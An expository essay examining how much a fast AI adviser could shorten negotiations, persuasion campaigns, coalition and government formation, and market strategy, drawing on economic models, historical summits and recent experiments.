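In all these examples, Aruna and Mohan know what the house is worth to each other. Real negotiators seldom know this, and each has a reason to hide how much the deal is worth to them. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) starts with a newspaper report of a 1969 meeting at Panmunjom in Korea, where an American general and a North Korean general sat with folded arms for four and a half hours without speaking. In his model, such silence conveys information because a buyer who stands to gain a lot from a deal loses more by waiting than one who stands to gain little. A long wait is therefore a believable sign that the buyer has little to gain.

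Cramton builds on 1987 work by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, who studied a seller whose valuation everyone knows and a buyer who may be one of two types. They let each side choose how long to wait before making an offer, and found an equilibrium in which the parties may take a long time to agree even if they could exchange offers almost instantly. Cramton extends their model to a range of valuations on both sides. In his equilibrium, both sides stay silent until the more eager one makes an offer. The other accepts or waits before countering, and they settle after at most two offers.

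His formula for the wait shows what speed can and cannot change. When offers can follow each other quickly, a buyer who refuses the seller's offer has to wait

(1/*r*) × ln(*G*/*g*)

before countering, where *r* is the rate at which delay destroys value, *g* is the surplus the deal would create with this buyer, and *G* is the surplus with a buyer who would be just indifferent between accepting and refusing. Suppose that delay destroys 1% of the value per day, that the indifferent buyer values Aruna's house at £70,000, and that the actual buyer values it at £60,000. *G* is then £20,000 and *g* is £10,000, so the buyer has to wait about 69 days. He then offers £55,000 and Aruna accepts. A buyer with the higher valuation could pretend to be like him and save £5,000 on the price, but the 69 days would halve his gain of £15,000, and he does better by paying £60,000 straight away.

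A faster adviser could calculate the right wait in seconds but could not shorten the wait itself, which is believable only if the principal loses something as calendar time passes. Cramton notes that his equilibrium is one of a continuum of equilibria, so it is an example of how rational people might behave, not a prediction of how they will.

Being able to make offers very quickly can even weaken a seller who does not know what the buyer would pay. Cramton describes results by Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson showing that such a seller loses all bargaining power as the time between offers shrinks towards zero. Her offers quickly fall to the lowest price she would take, because the buyer refuses each price in the expectation of a lower one soon. The result requires that the buyer's strategy does not depend on the history of the talks. Cramton avoids it by assuming that someone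 who has made an offer must wait for a counteroffer before revising it. A principal with a fast adviser might want to commit to a similar limit, such as one new price a week.

People also read meaning into shorter delays. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) ran two-stage bargaining experiments in which sellers made offers that buyers could reject. Buyers rejected quickly when they were giving up little and slowly when the offer was nearly good enough, so a seller could estimate a buyer's valuation from how long the buyer took. This gives buyers an incentive to fake their response times.

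In Cramton's account, a quick offer suggests that its maker is eager, whereas in the experiments a quick refusal suggests that the price is far off. If an AI adviser always answers in a minute, its speed reveals nothing, at least once the other side knows that software is answering. Until then, a person may read eagerness into its offers or take its refusals to mean that there is no point in going on. The adviser could wait before sending, as a careful human negotiator would, but this uses up some of the time it had saved.

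### Deadlines and online bargaining

Deadlines are another reason an early offer may not bring an early agreement. In the 1980s, the economists Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker ran laboratory experiments in which pairs of people had a few minutes to agree on how to divide a prize. A large share of the agreements came in the last seconds. Changing the experimental conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

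Economists disagree about the cause. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) proposes that people lose track of time. In its model, a bargainer who does not know how near the deadline is may reasonably reject an ultimatum, and the other side then has to concede near the end to save the deal. This confusion gives the absent-minded side bargaining power. An adviser that always knows the time would remove the confusion and possibly that power.

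If both sides expect to settle at the end, a fast adviser helps little in the early weeks and much more in the last hours, when the other side also replies quickly. If the shipping company answers within half an hour during the final six hours, the two sides can fit in six rounds when the port also takes half an hour, and eleven when it takes one minute. The port can reply that fast only if its director is in the room or has settled her limits beforehand.

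The largest body of field evidence on bargaining comes from the auction site eBay, where a buyer can propose a price below the one listed and the two sides can exchange a few counteroffers. Each side has 48 hours to reply to an offer. Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake, Brad Larsen and Steven Tadelis studied more than 25 million such listings in a 2020 paper. About a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, as in Rubinstein's model, while the rest ended in a delayed agreement or no agreement. Buyers and sellers tended to match each other's concessions and were especially likely to propose or accept the midpoint between the last two offers.

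The habit of splitting the difference weakens the case that replying faster gets a better price. If people do it out of a sense of fairness, the price depends on the opening offers, and replying in an hour instead of a day changes little. But Backus and his colleagues also found that buyers and sellers with better alternatives got better prices. The eBay evidence comes from fairly small purchases by people who mostly never meet again, and it does not directly test whether the faster side gets more.

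### AI agents bargaining over a supply contract

AI systems have recently played something close to Rubinstein's game. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller that made goods for $30 a unit bargained with a buyer that could resell them for $60, and the two had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Liang and Xu told only the buyer whether demand was high or low, but told both agents how much each side lost from every round of delay.

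In theory, rational players would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The agents took 2.98 in the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model bargained against a copy of itself. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, not counting the cost of delay. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and captured more of the surplus (98.9% against 91.0%). Sellers that moved first usually opened with a quantity suited to average demand, while the theory calls for an offer that would reveal the buyer's type. The agents made up for this in later rounds.

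With delay included, the agents lost about a third of the possible surplus, but this figure depends on how harshly the experiment penalised waiting. Each extra round reduced a side's remaining gain by 10% to 60%, a setting Liang and Xu call a stress test. If a round took a week and the discount rate were 10% a year, the 1.73 extra rounds would reduce the gain by about 0.3%. They would still add about 12 days to the port's talks, where approval and reply take seven days a round.

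When Liang and Xu let one model, GPT-5.2, reason more before each move, it settled in fewer rounds, but this did not change how the two sides split the surplus. The extra reasoning is useful to a principal whose counterpart takes days to reply, because each round avoided saves days of waiting.

Of the factors the experiment varied, patience affected the split most. When the seller was patient and the buyer was not, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but the AI buyers got 40%. With the positions reversed, theory predicted 91% and the AI buyers got 71%. All nine models responded to differences in patience less than theory predicts and settled closer to an even split, so the 99.4% in the worked example would probably shrink even between two AI systems. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experiment's design explained, but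 the design explained only about 15% of the total.

Liang and Xu conclude from this that a firm loses nothing by telling its agent to bargain as if it were very patient, because a round between two AI agents takes seconds and the real delay comes from human review and approval. This makes sense when both sides use agents, but if the other side is a person who takes a week to reply, every extra round of holding out adds a week. Liang and Xu also made both agents accept the stated level of patience by putting it in their instructions. A human counterpart has no reason to believe a claim of patience that a firm can make without giving anything up.

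The results also support keeping some form of approval. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, despite instructions not to, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking each contract's profit for the weaker models, which would take seconds. None of the negotiations involved a person, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

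### Putting the people in one place

Response times are fixed in these models, but real parties can agree to shorten them. In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter brought the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, a presidential retreat in Maryland, and kept the press away for thirteen days. Sadat and Begin got on so badly that they hardly met after the first few days. American officials carried a single draft agreement between them, noted the objections and rewrote it more than twenty times. They produced a new draft about every fourteen hours, whereas a reply had previously taken weeks.

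In November 1995, the United States did the same with the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia, at an air force base near Dayton, Ohio. After three weeks, they agreed on terms to end the war in Bosnia. Both sets of talks finished under a deadline the Americans had set, as one would expect from the experiments on deadlines.

Seclusion makes a fast adviser more useful because analysis takes up a larger share of each round. Outside seclusion, the port's adviser could speed up the talks by a factor of at most 1.43. Suppose the director and the company's managers moved into one hotel, so that approval took one hour and a reply took three. If a human adviser could cut her analysis to eight hours, each round would last twelve hours. A very fast AI would shorten that to about four, raising the maximum speedup to a factor of 3. Twelve rounds would then take about 48 hours instead of 144.

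At Camp David, a fast adviser could have shortened the drafting, and perhaps found wording that met both sides' objections in fewer attempts. At Dayton, it could have helped with the maps, although the Americans had brought military mapmakers and a computer model of the terrain, which already made this work much faster than on paper. Late in the talks, the delegations realised that their map gave the Bosnian-Croat federation about 55% of the country instead of the agreed 51%. Software that added up the territory after every change could have shown this days earlier. The delegations would still have had to settle who would give up the extra 4%, which they ended up arguing about with little time left.

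The leaders' hesitation probably took longer than the drafting. Sadat had packed to leave before Carter talked him into staying. Begin held out for days over the Israeli settlements in Sinai and finally agreed only to let the Israeli parliament decide. Ten days after the summit, parliament voted to remove them. Egypt and Israel had given themselves three months to turn the Camp David framework into a peace treaty, but they took six, and the negotiators were back in their own capitals for much of that time.

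## Persuasion and coalition-building at the pace of the people involved

At Camp David, Carter had to win over two men and could keep both in one place. A minister trying to pass a law, or a campaign trying to win a referendum, has to persuade many more people, who have other things to do. Each conversation takes as long as people need to read, speak and type. Reaching everybody takes less time when more conversations can run at once, and an AI can hold thousands. People also need time to trust whoever is persuading them, and a new view may not last long after the conversation. A faster adviser affects each of these differently.

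### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

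All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
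|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154 crowd workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They made about 50% more factual claims than before, but their improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

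### Speed or volume

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

Speed could help so much because readers had time to spare. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a participant needed about 14 seconds to read a debater's reply and spent most of the other 95 seconds waiting. The AI filled that time with text. But 294 words already take over a minute to read, and an AI a hundred times faster would save less than a second per message. In a text conversation, speed helps only until the AI writes as fast as the other person can read, and today's models already do.

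The researchers changed the delay and the length of the replies together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Other results point to the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one suits the reader, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

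Part of the AI's advantage may also come from the rules of the experiment, which barred human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for an answer. A canvasser with a file of prepared arguments could send 300 words almost as quickly as an AI, and a slow adviser could have written that file the week before. If volume persuades people, having plenty of material ready matters more than thinking fast during the conversation.

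### What the results mean for the sceptics' prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think people already persuade about as well as the task allows. They also consider superhuman speed irrelevant in most areas, because few tasks require it. The experiments count against this reasoning. Debaters and canvassers clearly did not persuade as well as 14 minutes of text allows, and the AI appears to have done better because of its rate of output.

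Their prediction is harder to judge, because changing one's mind about a policy in a survey has no consequences for the participant. Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment came closer to testing it by asking participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity willingly, and that objection applies at least as strongly to £1.

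Nobody has shown that AI is better at talking people into something that harms them, but an adviser seldom needs to do that. A minister usually looks for legislators who would gain from her bill, and the evidence that AI can out-argue professionals is relevant to persuading them.

Changing someone's opinion also doesn't guarantee that they will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), largely the same researchers found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to supply information had a relatively large effect on attitudes but no such advantage for actions. A principal who needs a signature may therefore gain less from presenting many facts than the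 results on opinions suggest.

### Thousands of conversations at once

Suppose a referendum campaign wants to talk to 100,000 voters for 14 minutes each. Those 23,300 or so hours of conversation would take 100 canvassers nearly six weeks at 40 hours a week. An AI that can run any number of copies could finish in one evening if every voter were free. The voters' availability then becomes the limit. Even in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where participants had come to the website to talk, those assigned to a human persuader went without a partner more often than those assigned to an AI, because a human persuader had to be free.

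Voters outside an experiment may not be willing to talk at all. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour and note that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get otherwise. Messaging services also check who is sending messages, and may check more strictly as AI improves.

Holding many conversations at once helps least when there are few people to persuade. A government one vote short may have only three legislators worth approaching. A human whip can see all three in an afternoon, so an AI's ability to talk to thousands of people at once would not help.

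### How long a changed view lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

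Much of the persuasive effect is probably lost early. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of chats with GPT-4o, which lasted nine minutes on average, remained after a month. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested five-minute chatbot conversations on 1,104 American Democrats, who discussed either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. Among the 924 who returned a week later, those who had discussed Republicans still felt slightly warmer towards them, by about 0.15 standard deviations.

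The effects of persuasion fade, so they matter most just before a decision. A campaign with 100 canvassers has to start six weeks before the vote, and voters it reaches in the first week will have partly returned to their earlier views by polling day. An AI could hold every conversation in the last few days. This is one of the clearest gains from speed in persuasion, and it exists because the date of the vote is fixed.

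One good conversation helps much less when a plan needs someone to hold a position for years. The adviser could easily repeat the conversation every month, but each repetition takes more of the other person's time and patience. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

The participants also did not know their persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people are often persuaded by friends or doctors they already trust, and that the AI's advantage may not hold against such persuaders. A legislator who has worked with her party's whip for ten years has seen which of his promises he kept. An AI adviser can write the whip's message for him, but a new AI adviser writing to her in its own name would have no such record.

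### Why a coalition takes longer than its conversations

Five towns forming a coalition to share the cost of a flood barrier need much longer than the talks themselves would take, largely because each town's promise depends on the others'. The second town will pay only if the first does, and each mayor has to ask her council before she can promise anything. If each of the ten pairs of towns needed two hours to settle its differences, the talks would take 20 hours, which is less than three working days.

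Suppose each council takes a week to answer and has a 20% chance of objecting to any given draft. If any council objects, the organiser has to write a new draft and all five councils have to consider it afresh. A human adviser needs two days per draft, and a very fast AI needs almost no time.

The towns can answer at the same time if they use a *conditional commitment*, a signature that binds a town only once all five have signed. All five accept a draft with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the organiser needs about three drafts on average, and the councils take about three weeks to answer them. If each town instead insists on seeing the previous town's signature, the answers come one at a time, and an objection from the fourth town sends the new draft back to the first. With *p* as the chance that a town accepts, the expected number of weekly answers is

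(1 − *p*⁵) / ((1 − *p*)*p*⁵),

which is about 10.3 for *p* = 0.8.

| Expected time to agreement | Human adviser | Very fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| Councils answer together, 20% object | 27.5 days | 21.4 days |
| Councils answer in turn, 20% object | 77.9 days | 71.8 days |
| Councils answer together, 5% object | 11.6 days | 9.0 days |
| Councils answer in turn, 5% object | 43.5 days | 40.9 days |

When a fifth of the councils object, instant drafting saves six days whether the councils answer together or in turn. Drafts that fewer councils object to save 16 days if the councils answer together and 34 if they answer in turn. Persuading the towns to sign at the same time saves about 50 days. The example somewhat exaggerates the number of drafts, since a council is less likely to object again once its objection has been met. But as in the port's lease talks, improving the drafts saves more time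 than writing them faster.

The towns cannot always sign together. A mayor uses up goodwill when she asks her council to back an unpopular tax, and she may refuse to ask until she sees that the other towns are serious. If the towns wait for one another, none of them will sign. Each town also knows that the agreement fails without it, so any of them can hold out for a better share. The organiser therefore faces five possible holdouts, compared with one in two-party bargaining.

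Some promises also have to be tested before anyone will rely on them. If the first town doubts that the second will keep paying for upkeep, it may want to see next year's payment before it commits its own money. An adviser can't make next year's budget arrive sooner, but a good one might suggest monthly payments, so that the first test comes after a month.

### How long governments take to form

Government formation provides the best long-run record of how quickly coalitions form, because elections and swearing-in ceremonies have exact dates. *Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation* (2024) covers 17 West European democracies from 1945 to 2019. The average time to form a government in Western Europe rose from about one month between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s to about two months between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, even though party staff had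 email, spreadsheets and mobile phones by then. Greece, France and the United Kingdom normally need less than a week, while Belgium and the Netherlands have averaged about three months since the Second World War.

Belgium holds the record for the longest peacetime period without a government, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest time without a government in peacetime*. It went 541 days without a new government after the election of 13 June 2010, while a caretaker government stayed in office. The New Flemish Alliance, which ultimately wants an independent Flanders, had become the largest party in the Dutch-speaking north, and the socialists had won in French-speaking Wallonia. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, reported that the parties spent the early talks on constitutional reform and had not begun to negotiate a cabinet. The political scientist Peter Van Aelst (2014),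 in *The early signs are that Belgium is heading toward more political deadlock*, considered the divide between French- and Dutch-speaking parties exceptionally difficult to overcome. In those 541 days, an adviser thinking a hundred times faster than a person would have had 148 subjective years to draft compromises, but each side's leaders would still have had to defend the result to voters who wanted conflicting things.

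The Dutch coalition talks of 2021 began with a loss of trust. Soon after the election of 17 March, leaked notes showed that Prime Minister Mark Rutte had discussed moving a critical member of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt, to a job elsewhere. Parliament passed a motion of censure against Rutte, but he stayed on. Bart Meijer of Reuters reported in October that the parties had spent months stuck on who could join the talks. They reached a deal on 13 December, 271 days after the election. DW's *Dutch parties to form government 9 months after vote* (2021) reported that they planned to take it to their own lawmakers the next day and to parliament the day after. The ministers took office on 10 January 2022, 28 days after the deal and 299 days after the election, in a government of the same four parties as before.

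Political scientists give three main reasons for such delays. Parties do not know what the others would accept, doubt that the others will keep their promises, and have many posts and policies to settle. In *Bargaining Delays in the Government Formation Process* (2010), which covers 16 countries from 1944 to 1998, Sona Golder found that uncertainty about which cabinets were acceptable always lengthened the talks. Having more parties, or parties further apart, lengthened them only when there was also enough uncertainty.

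An AI adviser can speed up the complicated part of coalition talks most. For example, it can compare every way of dividing twenty ministries among four parties within minutes. It may slightly reduce uncertainty about what other parties will accept by trying out offers on simulated party members. But parties mostly find this out by making offers and having them refused, which limits how much a fast adviser can shorten the talks.

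Coalition talks are shorter when the partners know each other. Ecker and Meyer (2017) studied attempts to form governments in 19 European countries and found that parties agreed sooner if they had just governed together, if their policies were close, or if their leaders had been in charge for longer. Bäck, Debus and Imre (2025), in *Incumbency advantages, Prime Minister replacements and government formation*, found the same advantage for outgoing coalitions in 127 attempts to form governments in the German states. The advantage was significantly weaker when the state had changed its prime minister since the previous election, which suggests that some of the trust had been between individuals. An AI adviser can give a new leader some of the knowledge that comes from working together by briefing her on everything her counterpart has said in public, but she would still have no experience of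 him keeping his word to her.

The Dutch case shows that familiarity can also slow talks. The four parties knew each other well, and their shared history included the Omtzigt affair. In Sweden, promises to voters caused the delay. Parties had declared before the 2018 election whom they would govern with, but neither bloc won a majority. It took 134 days and several failed attempts before two centre-right parties agreed to support a government led by their usual opponents. The 2024 study drew on interviews with 37 of the people involved and found that distrust between parties that had never worked together had prolonged the talks.

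Bäck, Debus and Imre cite earlier work suggesting that coalitions that negotiate for longer may pass more reforms once in office, because the partners learn each other's priorities and build trust. If so, an AI adviser that cut the talks to a week might make the resulting government less effective.

### AI that drafts the common text

AI might speed up coalition-building by mediating and looking for wording that everyone can accept. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built such a system, the Habermas Machine, and in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* they called their method "time-efficient, fair, scalable". The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* describes tests of it with more than 5,700 people in the UK. Participants in groups of three to five wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted several group statements. It predicted how each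 participant would rank them, chose the winner of a simulated election, and revised that statement in response to the group's criticisms.

Participants consistently preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Habermas Machine*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that people's views moved closer together after AI mediation but not without mediation. This supports AI mediation more strongly than faster drafting would, because reducing objections in the flood-barrier example saved several times as many days as instant drafting.

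The AI mediator saved only a little time. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, it wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. If a mediator takes five minutes per statement and a group needs a first statement and a revision, the AI saves about ten minutes. The participants still had to write their opinions, read the statements and criticise them at their own speed. The larger benefit may be that one system can serve thousands of groups at once, since good human mediators are scarce.

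The tests also left out most of what slows real coalition-building. Participants could endorse a statement without giving anything up or keeping to it afterwards, and they had no party members to consult. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. A mediator of this kind could have given the Dutch parties a draft on the first day of talks, but the draft would have been of little use until they had agreed on who should take part.

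## Markets that wait on customers and competitors

A shop can change its prices the same day without asking anyone, and stock exchanges match buy and sell orders in a fraction of a second without waiting for a human reply. But most business strategy still depends on people outside the firm. Customers have to notice a new product and try it. A hospital that wants new scheduling software has to find the money and have its lawyers read the contract. Rivals have to decide whether to match a price cut, and the firm has to wait for enough sales to tell whether its plan worked.

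### Rivals that reprice once a week

How quickly a firm can respond to its rivals affects the prices those rivals set. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers, labelled A to E, from April 2018 to October 2019. They compared what each retailer charged for identical products.

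| Retailer | When it changes prices | Average price compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | – |
| B | At any hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The two fastest retailers appear to use software that tracks the slow ones' prices. When D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product about 0.8 more times over the next three days than it otherwise would have, a 13% increase. B made about 0.3 more changes, a 34% increase. Brown and MacKay estimated this by comparing weeks when D changed a product's price with weeks when it could have but did not.

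They explain why speed matters with an example of two firms that have no costs. The number of units each firm sells is 1 minus its own price plus the other firm's price. If both set prices once a week at the same moment, each charges 1 and earns 1. Suppose instead that one firm, Fast, can change its price as soon as it sees what the other, Slow, is charging. Fast's most profitable price is always halfway between 1 and Slow's price.

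Slow can work this out in advance. If it raises its price by 10 pence, Fast will raise its own by 5 pence, so Slow will lose only half as many sales as it would if Fast's price stayed the same. If Slow cuts its price, Fast will cut its own too, and Slow will gain only half as many. Slow therefore has less reason to compete on price. It charges 1.50, Fast undercuts it at 1.25, and both earn more than before.

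The gain depends on how much of the week passes before Fast can respond. If customers arrive evenly through the week, Brown and MacKay's formulas give these results:

| How often Fast reprices | Slow's price | Fast's price | Slow's profit | Fast's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice a week | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Every day | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.44 |
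| Every hour | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

Fast gets 78% of its maximum possible gain from speed by switching from weekly to daily repricing. Going from hourly to instant repricing would add less than half a percent to its profit. Because Slow moves once a week, a faster adviser would have little more to respond to.

Both firms gain here because their customers pay more, whereas in the bargaining models the faster side's gain came out of the slower side's share. Slow would lose by catching up, because both firms would go back to charging 1 if they repriced equally often. According to Brown and MacKay, a firm in Slow's position might pay to keep its old system.

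Prices can also stay high when both firms are fast, if each commits to a fixed rule. Suppose each firm's software always charges 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both then charge 1.50, the price that two colluding firms would choose, and neither can do better by changing its own rule. The firms don't have to communicate or punish each other for price cuts. This is one of many possible outcomes, and it works because each firm changes its rule less often than its software changes prices. If an AI adviser reconsidered the pricing strategy every time the software updated its price, rivals could no longer count on the rule, and the firm would lose this advantage.

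Automatic pricing rules can also go badly wrong. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each pair of updates raised the price by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

To estimate the effect on real prices, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the five retailers. They estimated that, compared with all five setting prices simultaneously, unequal speed raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and reduced the benefit to consumers by 4.1%. Retailer A's profits rose by 22%, while D's and E's rose by about 4%. If the same effects held across all the personal care products these retailers sold online, worth about $6 billion a year, consumers would lose roughly $300 million a year.

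These estimates probably overstate the effect. The fitted model assumes that the faster retailers respond before the slower ones have sold much, but A and B took two to three days to respond to D. If Fast took three days out of seven to respond in the two-firm example, Slow would charge about 1.24 instead of 1.50. The speed differences also explain little of the price gaps in the first table. In the fitted model, E would charge 36% more than A even if all five set prices at the same time, because E's customers are less inclined to shop elsewhere.

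The slow retailers may also find it hard to change their schedules. Brown and MacKay suggest that some retailers depend on systems built for physical shops, and that frequent price changes may disrupt their marketing or stock management. A retailer that repriced weekly would probably have to reorganise before it could use hourly advice.

### More software for the same users

Customers can limit the value of speed even when no rival responds. Software is a good place to look for this limit because AI has made writing code much faster and app stores record how many people use the resulting apps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

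The tools included autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and agents that write and edit code while the developer supervises. The effects shrank as the work got closer to a finished product.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
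| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues found that the combined effects of autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that work alone raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. They explain the smaller gains at later stages with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this effort. In the fitted model, a tool that wrote code infinitely fast but helped with nothing else would raise releases by only about 9%, which is roughly what autocomplete has already achieved. Agents do better partly because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review.

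A newly released product still has to find customers. The monthly number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month to about 13,000. Google's Play Store had been adding fewer apps every year, but the number of new apps stabilised and then recovered somewhat.

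Demirer and colleagues also measured how much use each month's new apps received in their first three months, counting ratings on the App Store and downloads on the other two stores. Total use did not rise in any store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads from 18% to 31%.

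The extra apps may be worse, because AI lets people publish apps that weren't worth the trouble before. Or they may be as good as earlier apps, but people have limited attention and need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. If the apps are worse, an adviser with good judgement could help by recommending fewer and better ones. If people are slow to find them, even a good app has to wait for users, and a faster adviser would mostly add to the number of apps waiting to be found.

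Demirer and colleagues' evidence covers little more than a year of coding agents, so use may still catch up. It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and ratings are a rough measure of how much people value an app. Software may not be typical, either. They cite research on Amazon's bookshop, where AI helped triple the number of new books and many books with small audiences together gave readers a real benefit.

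### AI advice to small businesses in Kenya

Demirer and colleagues studied tools that produce things, but the best evidence on advice is a randomised trial by Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food restaurants, poultry farms and computer shops. Half could ask an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp as often as they liked. The other half received a business training guide, which earlier research suggested would have almost no effect. The researchers surveyed the owners about their revenues and profits four times over two months.

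*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found no clear average effect of the assistant. Before the trial, the researchers had planned to compare owners whose businesses had been performing above the median with those whose businesses had been below it. In the version published in Management Science, the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%", a larger but less certain effect.

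Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions, got similar answers, and were about equally likely to change something as a result. They seem to have differed in which suggestions they chose. Weaker owners were especially likely to follow general advice to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can lose money if it doesn't suit the business. Stronger owners found changes that fitted their situation, such as another source of electricity during power cuts or a new detergent for a car wash. This finding comes from Otis and colleagues' exploratory analysis of chat messages and survey answers, which is less reliable than their comparison of revenues and profits.

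If this is right, the limit was the owner's judgement, and quicker answers would not have helped. The assistant already replied far faster than a consultant could, and the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Trying each for two weeks, one after another, would take about eleven months. A faster adviser could supply more suggestions but would not shorten the trials.

A better adviser might help the weaker owners more by sending three well-chosen suggestions. Current models may be better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, at working out what suits a particular business. For the stronger owners, the estimated gain roughly matched that from the most effective business training programmes, at a fraction of the cost.

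The trial also shows how hard it is to tell whether advice has worked. Small firms' revenues vary a great deal from week to week. Even with 640 businesses and several rounds of surveys, Otis and colleagues could not rule out that the average effect was zero. A single owner who cuts prices and then has a good month has much less evidence that the advice worked.

### How long a price test takes

Suppose an online shop sells a lamp for £40 that costs it £20, and 3% of visitors buy one. An AI adviser suggests charging £44. The shop would then earn £24 on each lamp instead of £20, so the higher price raises profit as long as more than 2.5% of visitors still buy. To test this, the shop shows the old price to a random half of its visitors and the new price to the rest.

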